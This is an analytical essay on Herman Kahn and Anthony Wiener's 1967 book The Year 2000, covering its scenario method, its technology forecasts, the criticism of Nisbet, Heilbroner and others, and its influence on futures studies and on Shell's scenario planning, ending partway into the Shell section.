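# The Year 2000 by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener: reception, criticism and influence on futures studies

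## What The Year 2000 set out to do

Herman Kahn and Anthony J. Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, published *The Year 2000: A Framework for Speculation on the Next Thirty-Three Years* with Macmillan in 1967. They extend long-run social and economic trends to the end of the century, sketch several alternative political worlds around them, and list technologies that might arrive by then. Much of the later argument about the book concerns whether they were forecasting at all, and their wording supports more than one answer.

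Kahn came to the subject from nuclear strategy. The RAND Corporation, then the research arm of the US Air Force, hired him as a mathematical physicist in 1947, when he was 25. *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*, by the historian Bretton Fosbrook (2017), describes how he became an expert in Monte Carlo methods, which estimate the odds of an outcome by running a random process many times. He then grew wary of them because one bad assumption could spoil the whole calculation. His 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War* made him notorious for arguing that a country could survive a nuclear war. The Wilson Quarterly's *Has Futurism Failed?* notes that people often name him as one of the models for Stanley Kubrick's Dr. Strangelove. In 1961 he co-founded the Hudson Institute in the suburbs of New York City, and the Defense Department's research agency became an early client. Wiener (1930–2012)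 was a founding member of the research staff, according to Hudson Institute's *Anthony J. Wiener*, and called himself a futurist.

### The Commission and the book

The book grew out of the Commission on the Year 2000, a group of scholars and officials that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences assembled with money from the Carnegie Corporation. The idea came from Lawrence K. Frank, a social psychologist and retired foundation official, who wrote to the Academy in January 1964 that the country needed to renew its traditional culture by deliberate planning. The sociologist Daniel Bell, who chaired the Commission, had the more prosaic hope of anticipating social problems and laying out choices early. In *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), which he edited from the Commission's early work, he recalls his dismay that Washington had "discovered" poverty and air pollution as if they were new. The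 members included Margaret Mead, Samuel Huntington and Daniel P. Moynihan. In an interview with Jonas Knatz, the historian Jenny Andersson places the Commission at the high point of the belief that governments could plan social change, and argues that it never really finished its task.

Kahn attended the first full meeting, in October 1965. The Commission then divided its work on method in two. Kahn and his Hudson colleagues undertook a series of papers on "alternative worlds" and on basic trend lines, such as population and national product, under different assumptions. Fred Charles Iklé, the economist Wassily Leontief and others wrote papers on the limits of forecasting. *The Year 2000* grew out of the Hudson half, so it contains the speculation without the warnings that other contributors were writing at the same time.

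Two accounts of the book's origin differ, but both seem to be right. In *New books*, a review for a Taiwanese magazine, Kiang (1968) reported that the Academy had entrusted the Commission's research to Kahn and Wiener. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, follows Kahn's biographer B. Bruce-Briggs and writes that the two men cobbled together five years of existing Hudson work. A note to Kahn and Wiener's essay in *Toward the Year 2000* shows that they wrote the book for the Commission, since they call the forthcoming Macmillan book "our volume for the Working Papers of the Commission". But much of the material was older. Fosbrook found that a passage on method in the book repeats, almost word for word, a report that Hudson wrote for the Pentagon in 1963, two years before the Commission first met. Fosbrook also writes that the Commission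 paid for the scenarios only after Bell's volume had appeared. The note is evidence against that order, since it already lists the book for publication in October 1967.

The two titles are easy to confuse, and the same note gives the Macmillan book an even closer working title, *Toward the Year 2000: A Framework for Speculation*. Bell's *Toward the Year 2000* first came out as the Summer 1967 issue of *Daedalus*, the Academy's journal, and Houghton Mifflin reissued it as a book in 1968. It contains transcripts of two working sessions and more than twenty essays by members and invited colleagues. Kahn and Wiener's 28-page essay in it serves as a short version of their own book. Criticism of the Commission's politics or membership therefore does not necessarily apply to *The Year 2000*.

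### From trends to scenarios

Kahn and Wiener start from a "multifold trend" of thirteen strands of change in Western societies. Most of the strands go back hundreds of years, and Kahn and Wiener expect them to continue until at least 2000. The first is the spread of "Sensate" culture, the sociologist Pitirim Sorokin's term for a culture that is worldly, empirical and secular. The next ten are the rise of middle-class, bureaucratic and merit-based elites; the accumulation of scientific knowledge; the organisation of change itself, through research and development; worldwide industrialisation; growing affluence and leisure; population growth; the shrinking importance of farming, mining and other primary occupations; urbanisation; literacy and education; and a growing capacity for mass destruction. The twelfth is a quickening tempo of change, and the thirteenth is the spread of all the others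 to the whole world. The book's wording differs a little from the essay's. A blog post, *The Year 2000* (2021), reproduces part of the book's list, in which manufacturing and other secondary occupations have begun to lose importance too.

Kahn and Wiener next divide the century into thirds and ask what a careful observer would have projected in 1900 or 1933. In 1900 that observer would have seen a confident, Western-dominated world with Germany, the United States, Russia and Japan on the rise. The following thirty-three years brought the First World War, the fall of five dynasties, the Soviet Union and the Great Depression. They concede that probably nobody speculating at the time would have predicted most of this. They knew that a projection like their own would have missed the main events of both earlier periods.

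The Year 2000 presents a projection that Kahn and Wiener call "surprise-free". To build it, they choose extrapolations that grow continuously out of the present and agree with the multifold trend, then correct them using the theory and evidence that shape current expectations. The surprise-free figure for world population in 2000 was 6.4 billion, compared with about 7.2 billion from a naive continuation of then-current growth. For American output per head, which stood at about $3,560 in 1965, they give a range from under $5,000 to more than $15,000, with their best estimate of total output close to the top. The projection leaves out invasion, revolution, famine, depression, new mass religions and a Chinese economy growing at 10 per cent a year. The only reason to prefer it is that it looks less surprising than any other single path. Kahn and Wiener add that thirty-three years without major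 surprises would be very surprising.

The Standard World is this projection filled in until it forms a coherent picture. Kahn and Wiener sort countries into five classes by income per head, from preindustrial, at $50 to $200 a year, to postindustrial, somewhere above $4,000, where most people work in services and businesses are no longer the main source of innovation. In their projection, the United States, Japan, Canada and much of Western Europe are visibly postindustrial by 2000, the Soviet Union and Italy have just become so, and China and India are still only partly industrialised. Kahn and Wiener acknowledge that they had to choose much of this themselves. Over such a long span, they say, the curve of probabilities often looks very flat, with no course of events clearly more likely than another, so anyone who wants predictions to explore must to some extent "make them up". They suggest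 that sceptical readers use the Standard World as a norm for comparison and disagreement.

Kahn and Wiener create eight "canonical variations" by changing chosen features of the Standard World. The variations fall into three families, with worlds that are more "integrated" than the standard one, more "inward-looking", or in greater "disarray". The integrated family has two members, one oriented to stability and the other to development. The other two families have three members each. In one the Communist movement decays, in another it gains ground while democratic morale weakens, and in the third it matters less than a dynamic Europe or Japan.

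The stability-oriented integrated world shows how the derivation works:

1. Take the Standard World and leave the projected population and output of the ten major powers where they are.
2. Raise the level of consultation between governments, until arms control and political co-ordination cover nearly all of them. Any world with this change belongs to the integrated family.
3. Decide what the co-ordination is for. If governments use it mainly to keep order, the world is stability-oriented; if they use it mainly to help poor countries grow, it is development-oriented.

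The stability-oriented case closely matches one of the questions Fosbrook draws from the variations: what if the world became co-ordinated but gave the third world no influence? Kahn and Wiener grant that an integrated world might reasonably grow faster, and with smaller gaps in income, than one in disarray, but they leave this out because it is not inevitable. This makes the eight worlds easy to compare, but it also means that economic growth stays the same while the politics around it changes. They did not expect history to follow any one of these worlds, and thought real events would mix the themes or alternate between them.

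A variation describes a condition of the world, and a scenario tells how events could lead there. Fosbrook mentions the collapse of NATO as another of Hudson's questions. A scenario on that subject has to specify which government leaves first, what Moscow does next and whether West Germany then wants its own nuclear weapons. Kahn valued scenarios because they forced analysts to deal with details they could avoid in a general discussion. He held that a specific guess, even one that later proved badly flawed, was often more useful than no guess. He and Wiener also borrowed from the sociologist Robert Merton the principle that analysts should state their assumptions in full, so that others can inspect and criticize them.

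After Wiener's death, Hudson Institute president Kenneth Weinstein praised the book in an institute tribute because it "tried to calculate the complex and unexpected ways" in which the future would differ. That description is generous to the book's baseline, which excludes the unexpected by definition. Only the variations and scenarios allow for some unexpected developments.

### Three lists of technologies

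The book's most quoted pages, 51 to 55, contain lists of possible inventions. The first list gives a hundred innovations "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". It includes personal pagers, "perhaps even two-way pocket phones", and pervasive business use of computers, but also human hibernation for months or years and artificial moons to light large areas at night. Some entries name a specific device, while others, such as new techniques in adult education, are so broad that they were almost certain to come true in some form.

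Kahn and Wiener explain the order of their hundred innovations in *Toward the Year 2000*. They thought most people would count the first twenty-five as plain progress. The next twenty-five are controversial, and many readers might want governments to hold them back. These include the power to choose the sex of unborn children and the pooling of personal records in high-speed computers. Kahn and Wiener included the last fifty because they found them interesting, and to show that a list of a hundred "almost certain" and significant innovations is fairly easy to draw up. They thank four people for suggestions and describe no formal procedure for choosing the items.

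A second list gives twenty-five "less likely but important possibilities", among them room-temperature superconductors, automated highways and "true" artificial intelligence. The third has ten far-fetched ideas, such as antigravity, interstellar travel and a life expectancy well beyond 150 years.

### Speculation or prediction

Kahn and Wiener deny early in the book that it is "an attempt to 'predict' any particular aspect of the future". Bell, quoted in American Scientist (1998), similarly described the study as an effort to sketch "alternative futures", meaning the likely results of different choices, so that policy makers could see the drawbacks of each. Kahn had his own reason to prefer description to advice, remarking at the Commission's first meeting that someone who describes a future world and gets it wrong bears less responsibility than someone who has recommended a policy.

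The first technology list is hard to reconcile with the denial. On page 50, in a passage Muehlhauser quotes, Kahn and Wiener write that for each of the hundred items, some "responsible opinion" can be found that argues "a great likelihood" of success before 2000. They add, "We would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates."

On one reading, Kahn and Wiener expected 90 to 95 of the hundred innovations to arrive. On another, the percentage is only the share of items on which they sided with the optimistic expert, and how likely each item was depends on what "a great likelihood" means. Muehlhauser suggests that it might mean anything from 65 to 90 per cent, in which case they should have expected about 60 to 85 of the innovations to arrive.

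Muehlhauser favours the stronger reading, based on the second list. Kahn and Wiener describe its twenty-five items as "even money bets, give or take a factor of five", which taken literally means odds between one to five and five to one, or probabilities between about 17 and 83 per cent. If everything on the first list is likelier than everything on the second, each of the first list's hundred items must have a probability above 83 per cent. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the lists' probabilities do not overlap. Kahn and Wiener said only that success on the second list was "substantially less likely", which could be true of typical items even if some on the second list were likelier than some on the first.

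Kahn and Wiener's essay in *Toward the Year 2000* gives some support to the stronger reading. They introduce the hundred technologies there as areas in which innovation "will almost certainly occur", although they use only "likely" in the list's heading. Their claim that they were not predicting is believable for the Standard World and its variations, which they admit they partly made up, but it is much harder to accept for the technologies, where they named outcomes, set a date and said how confident they were.

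*The Year 2000* was a working paper for a scholarly commission that ran to 431 pages and cost $9.95. Fosbrook calls it an unintentional bestseller. Bruce-Briggs credits it with giving Kahn a second public career, as the leader of futurology, and large companies were soon paying to hear him. The German edition appeared in 1968 under a title with none of the book's caution, *Ihr werdet es erleben: Voraussagen der Wissenschaft bis zum Jahre 2000* ("You will live to see it: the predictions of science up to the year 2000").

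## What critics objected to

Many readers encountered Kahn and Wiener's projections before the book came out. *Year 2000* (1967), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, appeared in August 1967, two months before Macmillan published the book. It repeated Wiener's forecast that almost half of Americans would live in three super-cities, under a headline about home computers and the disappearance of privacy. It also presented Wiener's figures alongside those of Martin Shubik, an economist who wrote for Bell's volume. Much of the criticism similarly addresses Kahn and Wiener's work together with other people's, and some of the best-known objections to *The Year 2000* come from reviews of other works.

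### Trends and what breaks them

The sociologist Robert Nisbet (1968) attacked "the historical-prediction business" in *The Year 2000 and All That*, an essay for *Commentary*. By this he meant four recent books on the year 2000 and the professional forecasting institutes, bureaus and commissions in France, England and the United States. He placed Kahn in a line of trend-finders that included Marx, Tocqueville and the economist Stuart Chase.

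The blog Hyehudi reprints the core of Nisbet's argument. He argues that historians construct a trend afterwards, from a past they have already selected, and that it then seems to have the direction and necessity of a growing plant. In his view, societies do not grow this way. Events follow one another in time without one producing the next, and small changes do not add up, steadily and in one direction, to large ones. He attributes large changes to the Random Event, the Genius, the Prophet and the Maniac. Forecasters admit that they cannot foresee these four and offer to deal with changes that have other causes, but Nisbet replies that "there really aren't any; not any worth looking at anyhow". This leaves them to predict that, barring catastrophe, there will still be schools, families and magazines like *Commentary*, and he doubts that computers, game theory or systems analysis could add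 much to that.

Kahn and Wiener supplied some of Nisbet's best evidence when they admitted how little an observer in 1900 or 1933 would have foreseen. In *Toward the Year 2000*, their list of unforeseen developments from 1933 to 1966 includes a second devastation of Europe, mass murder and forced migration, decolonisation and a Chinese atomic bomb. Within a page or so, they also trace Nazism to "identifiable and historically continuous" forces in Western culture. This is the habit Nisbet complains of, since that continuity did not help anyone in 1900 foresee Nazism.

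Nisbet's argument rules out too much. He accepts predictions that things will persist but rejects predictions of trends, though a trend is often only a rate that persists. Iklé points out in his essay for the Commission that any prediction not based on pure logic assumes that past regularities will hold, as does everything else people learn from experience. Nisbet's confidence that schools will survive rests on the same assumption. And some small changes do accumulate into enormous differences, without any genius or maniac. American output was about $692 billion in 1965. Growth of 2.2 per cent a year would bring it to roughly $1,500 billion by 2000, near Kahn and Wiener's low figure, and growth of 5 per cent would bring it close to their high figure of $4,000 billion.

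Trends also break for reasons that are not on Nisbet's list. The oceanographer Roger Revelle reminded the Commission of a 1935 projection that the United States would have 165 million people by 1990. The population had reached 190 million by 1965. The man who organised the work had warned that the figure depended on the low birth rates of the 1930s, but everybody ignored the warning. The projection failed because millions of couples had more children, although Nisbet could partly answer that a war preceded the baby boom.

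By 1976 this criticism was common enough to appear in a TIME essay by Stefan Kanfer, who wrote that the maniac, the genius and the random event had shaped much of the century's history and that nobody could predict them. He then forecast, "given current trends", more old Americans and shorter working hours.

Kahn's defence is that he never trusted bare extrapolation, and that he and Wiener added the canonical variations for this reason. This does little to defend the Standard World. In a talk at Tufts University, preserved by the American Archive of Public Broadcasting as *Public Affairs; Herman Kahn*, he said that the multifold trend had run for about a thousand years and that he would assume it would run for another thirty. He did not much distinguish its ebbs and flows from his "lofty position", though he added that "if you're caught in one you'll notice it". If a whole dictatorship or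 world war can count as an ebb, no period of thirty-three years can count against the trend, so the trend is of little help in forecasting the next thirty-three.

The eight variations also exclude the sort of event Nisbet had in mind, which only the scenarios allow for. Kahn and Wiener keep the variations "within or fairly close to" the surprise-free projections, and even their worlds in "greater disarray" contain no large central war. Hudson's analysts were later fairly open about this limitation. *Hudson Standard World #1*, the Hudson Institute's outline for 1975–2000, calls its new baseline "surprise-free, largely business-as-usual", although it also gives separate headings to changes in the multifold trend and to important surprises.

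Nisbet's objection therefore holds against the Standard World as a forecast. It is much weaker against the Standard World as a norm from which to measure disagreement, which is the use Kahn and Wiener recommended to sceptics and for which Nisbet offers no substitute.

### Growth, capitalism and technology

The economist Robert Heilbroner took nearly the opposite view of trends from Nisbet. In The New York Review of Books in September 1968, he argued that population, technical knowledge and national commitments to growth push society forward in "more or less foreseeable ways", and that projecting them was the proper job of scientists. He was writing about the Commission's volume and mentioned the Macmillan book only in passing.

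One critic saw Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations as entertainment, but he found their projections of population and gross national product (GNP) interesting. The distinction is fair, because Kahn and Wiener say something about how they arrived at the projections but do not explain how they chose the innovations. A reader therefore cannot judge why human hibernation or programmed dreams should be on the list.

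Heilbroner's larger complaint was that the contributors never asked what followed from American society being capitalist. Bell had said that many American problems came from a "national society", in which any change quickly affects everyone, and not from capitalism. Heilbroner answered that this national society was a capitalist one. The contributors discussed America's place in the world and the need for planning without asking whether American corporations would keep investing their profits abroad, or how far the market's ties to the existing distribution of income might get in the way of planning.

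Growth then looks like a plain benefit. Heilbroner suspected that it could undermine the system that produced it:

1. Capitalism, like every other Western system, has relied on a large body of people without property, who take the work on offer because they have to.
2. Kahn and Wiener project a postindustrial world in which a family with two children has between $16,000 and $64,000 a year.
3. At that level of comfort, wages may no longer draw enough people into work they dislike.
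4. A rich market society may therefore need some way of allocating labour other than the market.

The incomes in the second step are probably too high. They appear to be Kahn and Wiener's postindustrial range of $4,000 to $16,000 a head, multiplied by four, but output per head includes investment and public spending that families do not take home. Kahn and Wiener did foresee the effect on motivation. In their postindustrial world, values oriented to work, achievement and advancement "erode", and efficiency is no longer a primary consideration. But they do not adjust their growth figures to reflect this. If Americans lose interest in getting ahead, it is not obvious why output should keep rising at about 5 per cent a year. Heilbroner's criticism is strongest on this point, and it applies to the book's projections as much as to the Commission.

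Other parts of his review apply only to the Commission. Three-quarters of its forty-odd contributors were natural or social scientists, and he found no artists, engineers, businessmen or students among them. He also thought they confused observing society from above, like astronomers, with working inside it for reform. Iklé had already noticed that the Commission's agenda closely resembled President Johnson's Great Society programme. This criticism applies less to Kahn and Wiener, who mostly described possible futures and left the recommendations to others.

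The label "technocratic" best fits Kahn and Wiener's view of government. At the Commission's first meeting Kahn remarked, "It is very easy to influence the government today." They credit much of the long postwar boom to better economic policy, and say they would be less optimistic if the violent swings of the interwar years had returned. Almost all governments, capitalist and Communist, seemed to them to be learning how to keep an economy stable and growing, with China as the possible exception. Their whole range of output figures depends on that success continuing.

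The label fits less well if it means a claim to scientific certainty. Olaf Helmer, a RAND researcher who worked on forecasting by polling experts, made that claim more than Kahn and Wiener did. According to Andersson's *The Great Future Debate and the Struggle for the World* (2012), Helmer boasted that a general theory of prediction would let people handle social problems as confidently as problems in physics. Journalists spread the idea. TIME's *THE FUTURISTS*, a 1966 essay on forecasters in general, found sceptics "plainly in the minority", and TIME's review of *The Year 2000* introduced Kahn and Wiener as "professional prophets" in a field that had given soothsaying "a scientific approach". Kahn was more modest at Tufts, where he said that one reason for such studies would be to guide policy, but "we just don't do the studies that well".

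The media theorist Marshall McLuhan and his co-author Barrington Nevitt attacked the book directly in *Take Today* (1972). They dismissed its "merely quantitative projections" as having no human content and wanted humanists to translate them into social dialogue. This is closer to abuse than to argument, and "merely quantitative" is wrong, because the multifold trend begins with a claim about culture and Kahn spent a good part of his Tufts talk on medieval cathedrals and the history of painting.

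Kahn's treatment of poverty gives the complaint more support. Kahn and Wiener expected the absolute gap in living standards between rich and poor countries to have "widened abysmally" by 2000. At Tufts, Kahn said that one could call the result an island of wealth in a sea of misery, but that he preferred to describe the same projection as 90 per cent of people having broken through the old barrier. His reason was that people compare themselves with their fathers and neighbours, not with Americans. India could plausibly triple its income of about $100 a head, which would bring it only to the level of Latin America. Americans considered that level intolerable, but Kahn thought an Indian would see a large improvement.

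Kahn and Wiener had fears of their own about technology, which counts against the charge that they were simply cheerful about it. They say that some of the twenty-five innovations they call controversial could speed the spread of nuclear weapons, destroy privacy or give governments and private bodies excessive power over individuals. Others would force decisions "too complex and far-reaching to be safely trusted" to anyone. They include rising carbon dioxide in the atmosphere in this group, as an example of a change to the whole environment. Kiang found a similar warning in the book, that culture and institutions can adapt only so far in so short a time. TIME's *The Future*, a report on the *Daedalus* issue, also found plenty of doubt in that issue and attributed it to "humanities experts".

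The sorting is odd, though. Simple new methods of lethal biological and chemical warfare come near the end of the list, among the last fifty items, rather than among the controversial twenty-five. Kahn and Wiener worried about technology, but none of these dangers slows the economy in any of their eight variations. Kiang reports that they saw no foreseeable limit to American economic development.

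*The Review of Politics* titled its 1968 review *The Future and The Nearsighted Faust*, after the scholar who bargains for knowledge and power. Kahn also invoked Faust in 1976, when he disputed *The Limits to Growth*. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote that report, published in 1972, for the Club of Rome, an international circle of businessmen, scientists and officials. The group built a computer model in which population, industrial output, food, pollution and the use of non-renewable resources affect one another. They concluded that if growth continued unchanged, it would reach the planet's limits within a hundred years, and population and industry would probably then fall steeply.

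Kahn and Wiener, by contrast, expected rich economies to depend less on cheap raw materials as work moved into services, and they saw no desperate shortage coming. Both books project exponential growth, but they differ on whether new technology and substitution can keep ahead of the limits.

Kahn replied in *The Next 200 Years* (1976), which he wrote with his Hudson colleagues Brown and Martel. In an extract titled *Technology and the Faustian Bargain*, they accept part of the Faust comparison, agreeing that mankind probably cannot stop the process voluntarily and safely. They argue that poor people want what they see the rich enjoying and will resist anyone who tries to withhold it, so ending growth would probably require extraordinarily repressive governments. They add that many advocates of zero growth already live well and do not mean what they say about redistribution. They put the odds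 at "five to one or better" that society will deal with all the serious long-term problems at an acceptable cost, which they call an intuitive conclusion.

The remark about motives has no bearing on whether resources will run out. The point about repression is much better, because anyone who proposes to hold output steady has to say who will enforce it. The comparison of risks is the weak part. Odds of five to one leave about one chance in six that some serious problem defeats everyone, and Kahn and colleagues assert that no other practical policy would do better, but they give no odds for any of the alternatives. Adam Yarmolinsky, a University of Massachusetts professor quoted by Kanfer, wondered whether people focused on a target centuries away would notice the pitfalls in front of them.

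TIME reported in 1976 that the Club of Rome had changed its position and now thought selective growth could narrow the gap between rich and poor nations. This weakened the case for a general halt to growth, but it did not show that Kahn's odds were right. The dispute does not affect Heilbroner's worry, which is about what happens if growth succeeds.

### The Cold War and the clients

Other critics objected to how American forecasters took conflict for granted and to the institutions that paid them. Kahn's war scenarios made him easy to criticize. Kiang describes one from the book in which the United States and Communist China exchange nuclear strikes. China loses, and American forces occupy Shanghai, Canton, Shantung and southern Manchuria. The Soviet Union then moves into Peking, northern Manchuria and Sinkiang, as Stalin moved into Poland in 1939.

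Writing for a magazine in Taiwan in April 1968, during the Cultural Revolution, Kiang objected that Kahn and Wiener had overlooked the turmoil on the mainland, not that their scenario was bellicose. He thought the turmoil might become a general revolt that the Chinese army could not contain. No such revolt came, but he had a point about the method, because China's internal politics hardly matter in the scenario's account of military moves.

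The scenario is weaker evidence of Cold War alarmism than it looks. By Kiang's account, Kahn and Wiener warn Americans against overestimating China and against believing that Communists have an almost magical ability to start revolutions. They doubt that Chinese missiles will much alter the balance of power. Kahn told his Tufts audience that a major nuclear war was hard to get into under almost any government policies, although he had said so with less confidence every year since 1962. The man who introduced him cited one of Kahn's calculations, which explains why Kahn kept returning to the subject. If the chance of nuclear war is one in fifty each year, the chance of at least one over thirty-three years is 1 − 0.98³³, or about 49 per cent.

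The framing is easier to see in the baseline, the Standard World and its variations, where most of the older nations get their security from general stability. The United States and the Soviet Union help maintain that stability by being willing to "intervene judiciously" wherever something threatens the balance. Kahn and Wiener published this in the middle of the Vietnam War. Four of the eight variations are defined by whether the Communist movement is decaying or gaining, and none is defined by what a poor country decides to do.

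The Soviet historian and sociologist Igor Bestuzhev-Lada attacked "bourgeois futurology" as a whole. Andersson explains that Soviet forecasters regarded their own work as scientific because it rested on Marxist theory. An East German dictionary of 1967 defined futurology as an attempt by bourgeois scientists in "imperialist states" to foresee the development of capitalism. The claim that class interest narrows a forecaster's view is worth considering, and Heilbroner, who was no Soviet spokesman, had seen a similar blind spot in the Commission. But Bestuzhev-Lada's attack is worth little as independent testimony, because he worked where the idea of an open future was dangerous. He apparently faced a threat of prison after attending an international futures conference in Bucharest in 1972. Andersson also finds Bestuzhev-Lada's own aim, to get people to act decisively to create the future they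 desire, hard to distinguish from Helmer's at RAND.

Johan Galtung, a Norwegian peace researcher, and Robert Jungk, a West German journalist, made the more serious case. In 1965, Jungk had already described American forecasters as social engineers who might help bring about the clash they predicted. In *Mankind 2000* (1969), quoted by Andersson, they warned that government departments, military establishments and large corporations had ordered and paid for "at least four fifths" of work on the future. They argued that insight into the future gives some control over the present, so the rich nations were acquiring the power to define everyone's future. Most developing nations seemed to accept that their future lay in catching up with where the developed nations already were. Galtung and Jungk wanted futures research to become international and democratic before this became a new kind of tyranny.

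Their fraction is plausible for the United States. TIME reported in 1966 that General Electric's forecasting centre employed 200 people and had a budget of more than $7 million a year, and that the Air Force gave RAND $15 million a year. *The Year 2000* is a mixed case, since part of it began as work for the Pentagon, while a grant funded the study for the Commission. Kahn said at Tufts that he valued the grant because working without a contract left room for play.

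A funder may not be able to dictate a forecaster's conclusions but can still decide which questions continue to be studied. The Ford Foundation paid for a rival project, Bertrand de Jouvenel's Futuribles in Paris, as a liberal alternative to Marxist planning. The foundation complained when de Jouvenel turned to the theory of conjecture, and it did not renew the grant when it ran out in 1967.

Galtung and Jungk's point about catching up fits the book better than their point about money. The book's income scale has only one top, and in 1967 the United States was closest to it, although Kahn and Wiener say they do not assume that every country in the middle of the scale will keep rising.

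## Influence on futures studies and corporate planning

Galtung and Jungk later founded their own organisation, which became part of the movement that made futures studies a field. People credit *The Year 2000* with influencing companies and futures studies in very different ways. Large companies hired Kahn and adopted parts of his method, while many founders of futures studies regarded him as an example of what to avoid. Historians can trace the companies' borrowing through seminars, contracts and reused scenario names. The opposition is harder to trace to this book because the opponents were usually attacking American forecasting as a whole.

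### The opponents and the plural "futures"

Kahn and Wiener entered a field that others were already organising. De Jouvenel had been running Futuribles, whose name shortens *futurs possibles* ("possible futures"), since the early 1960s. In Washington the businessman Edward Cornish founded the World Future Society, which took up questions of corporate and global governance. Bell and several RAND scientists created the Institute for the Future in 1968 as what Andersson calls a "civilian RAND". In her view, de Jouvenel's *The Art of Conjecture* came closest to being the new field's bible. He argued that reliable facts come only from the past, so anyone who studies the future must choose among many possible developments, a practice he preferred to call an art.

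Ossip Flechtheim, a Ukrainian-born Marxist political scientist, had coined the word "futurology" in the 1940s while in exile in New York. He wanted the field to ask what is desirable and hopeful as well as what is necessary or possible. He thought forecasting was deeply conservative because it kept projecting the destructive trends of the present. A forecaster can ask experts how likely a nuclear war is without asking whether anyone should run the risk. Flechtheim thought considering both questions together would make it obvious that an arms race is irrational.

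This is a fair criticism of the Standard World, which leaves readers to decide whether its growth is good. But wanting something is not evidence that it will happen. A futurist who mixes hopes with expectations makes it hard for readers to tell them apart, and even harder to check the expectations later.

Galtung and Jungk's organisation, Mankind 2000, came out of the peace movement. Jungk and James Wellesley-Wesley began the project at a disarmament conference in London in 1964, three years before Kahn and Wiener published, so the opposition cannot have started with their book. After a founding meeting in Oslo in 1968 and a conference in Kyoto in 1970, futurists from East and West created the World Futures Studies Federation in Bucharest in 1972. It adopted its statutes at UNESCO's Paris headquarters in 1973. Jungk also ran one of his "future workshops" in Bucharest, in which ordinary citizens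 discuss what they fear and want from the future of a neighbourhood, a hospital or the whole world.

The plural "futures" in the Federation's name caused trouble at the Bucharest conference. To the founders, it meant that the future was open and that people could choose among several. The Romanian government, which was hosting the conference and monitoring the guests, held to a doctrine that history could have only one outcome, and a party representative objected. Andersson heard this from two former presidents of the Federation in interviews nearly forty years later. Pavel Apostol, the Romanian philosopher who edited the charter, does not mention the incident in his handwritten account of the disputes. He had been imprisoned under Stalin and may have had good reason to omit it.

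Kahn had been writing about "alternative future worlds" since 1963, so the plural "futures" did not by itself set the Federation apart from him. Kahn and Wiener varied only the politics, while the Federation's founders wanted people to be able to choose the goals too, including whether a poor country should try to become like a rich one.

The Federation found this hard to put into practice. In 1973 its scientific committee turned down an invitation to meet in Tanzania because it doubted that an African country could organise a conference. By 1980 the Federation had 152 members from Europe and 71 from North America, but only 30 each from Africa and Asia. UNESCO twice refused it a higher status because the Federation did not sufficiently represent the world.

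The split was not complete either. The Federation accepted "establishment" futurists in principle, although the RAND group never joined. The Federation's members in 1974 included McLuhan, who had attacked Kahn and Wiener's book, and Robert Ayres, presumably the same Ayres who had promoted scenarios as a Hudson contractor.

Historians give Kahn different weight depending on which kind of influence they study. Andersson calls him the futurists' "bête noire", but in her account the main symbol of what they opposed is the Delphi method, RAND's technique of polling experts repeatedly until their estimates converge. Fosbrook, who writes about companies, starts with Kahn and argues that *The Year 2000* made long-term thinking a respectable business strategy. The two accounts are compatible, since the book may have mattered more to companies than to futures studies. Futures studies would probably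 have looked much the same without it, because the field's founders had their own theories and opposed something broader than Kahn's work. It is less clear that corporate planning would have.

### Hudson's paying audience

By the late 1960s many corporate planners distrusted their own forecasts, which mostly extended recent sales, spending and growth figures. The Hudson Institute offered them seminars at its campus in Croton-on-Hudson or at a conference centre in upstate New York. Executives and generals spent days at a time there while Kahn talked, told jokes and showed hundreds of slides on two projectors. The seminars covered the decade ahead in 1965 and, by 1968, the next thirty-three years, the period in the book's subtitle.

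In December 1969 Hudson began a study of the future of the corporation, which grew into its Corporate Environment Program the following year. Nearly 100 companies paid for it, among them IBM, Coca-Cola, General Electric, Mitsubishi, Volvo and Shell. They received papers, books of charts, and seminars in the United States, Europe and Japan.

Fosbrook finds that the programme's scenarios drifted towards straight-line growth and lost some of the book's ambivalence. So the clients were paying for something close to the Standard World, the part of the book most open to Nisbet's criticism. The list of sponsors is also weak evidence of influence, because a company can pay for a seminar without changing its plans. General Electric had started its own scenario work in 1967, before it joined Hudson's programme.

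Willis Harman adopted Hudson's method to argue against Hudson's baseline. He was an electrical engineer who had worked on LSD research until federal regulators stopped it in 1966. The next year he began directing a centre at the Stanford Research Institute, a contract research organisation in California. The US government paid the centre to develop alternative futures for education. Hudson had tried for the original contract and lost.

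Harman's group began with Hudson's Standard World but soon gave it up. Harman did not believe that technical ingenuity would relieve scarcity and inequality. If the Standard World came about, he expected it to bring pollution and ecological damage, because people who held the values behind modern technology might be unable to control its use. He thought a law against pollution would do little while people kept the beliefs about nature that had led them to pollute. He therefore distinguished his futures by the values people held in them.

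This improves on Kahn and Wiener, who expected the work ethic to erode yet kept growth the same. But Harman's own forecast was about as hard to refute as Kahn's thousand-year trend. On a White House conference panel with Kahn in 1972, Harman said that the transformation he described "is either upon us or it is not".

The government found Harman's critique of industrial society unusable and ended the centre's funding in 1972. In 1973 his colleague Arnold Mitchell adapted it into a report on lifestyles for corporate clients. A decade later, the report formed the basis of a market research system that advertisers used to sort consumers by their values.

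### What Shell kept and rejected

Shell, the Anglo-Dutch oil company, is the best-known corporate user of scenario planning. In 1965 it introduced a computerised planning system that looked six years ahead. Ted Newland, a Shell planner in London, became closely involved with Hudson a few years later. Pierre Wack, an economist at Shell's French company, also attended Hudson seminars. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) recalls that he and his colleagues knew Kahn's scenario approach and were "intrigued by its possibilities for corporate planning".

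They tried it in France, using two uncertainties. Natural gas might be plentiful or scarce, and the French government might open its oil market or keep favouring national companies. Combining these gave four scenarios, which suggested only obvious and conflicting strategies. Wack moved to London in 1971 to lead a scenario team with Newland, and its first four scenarios had the same defect. One was the existing plan, almost unchanged. The others varied the taxes charged by oil-producing governments, the rate of economic growth, and the competition from coal and nuclear power. Shell's top managers could find no use for them.

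Wack called scenarios of this kind "first-generation". They put numbers on uncertainties that managers already know about, and they help planners understand a problem but not act on it. A "decision scenario" has to change what managers assume about how the world works. To write one, planners first separate what is uncertain from what is "predetermined", the consequences of events that have already happened. Wack's example is heavy rain on the upper Ganges, after which anyone can forecast that the river will flood downstream within days.

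The oil scenarios of 1972 and 1973 show the difference:

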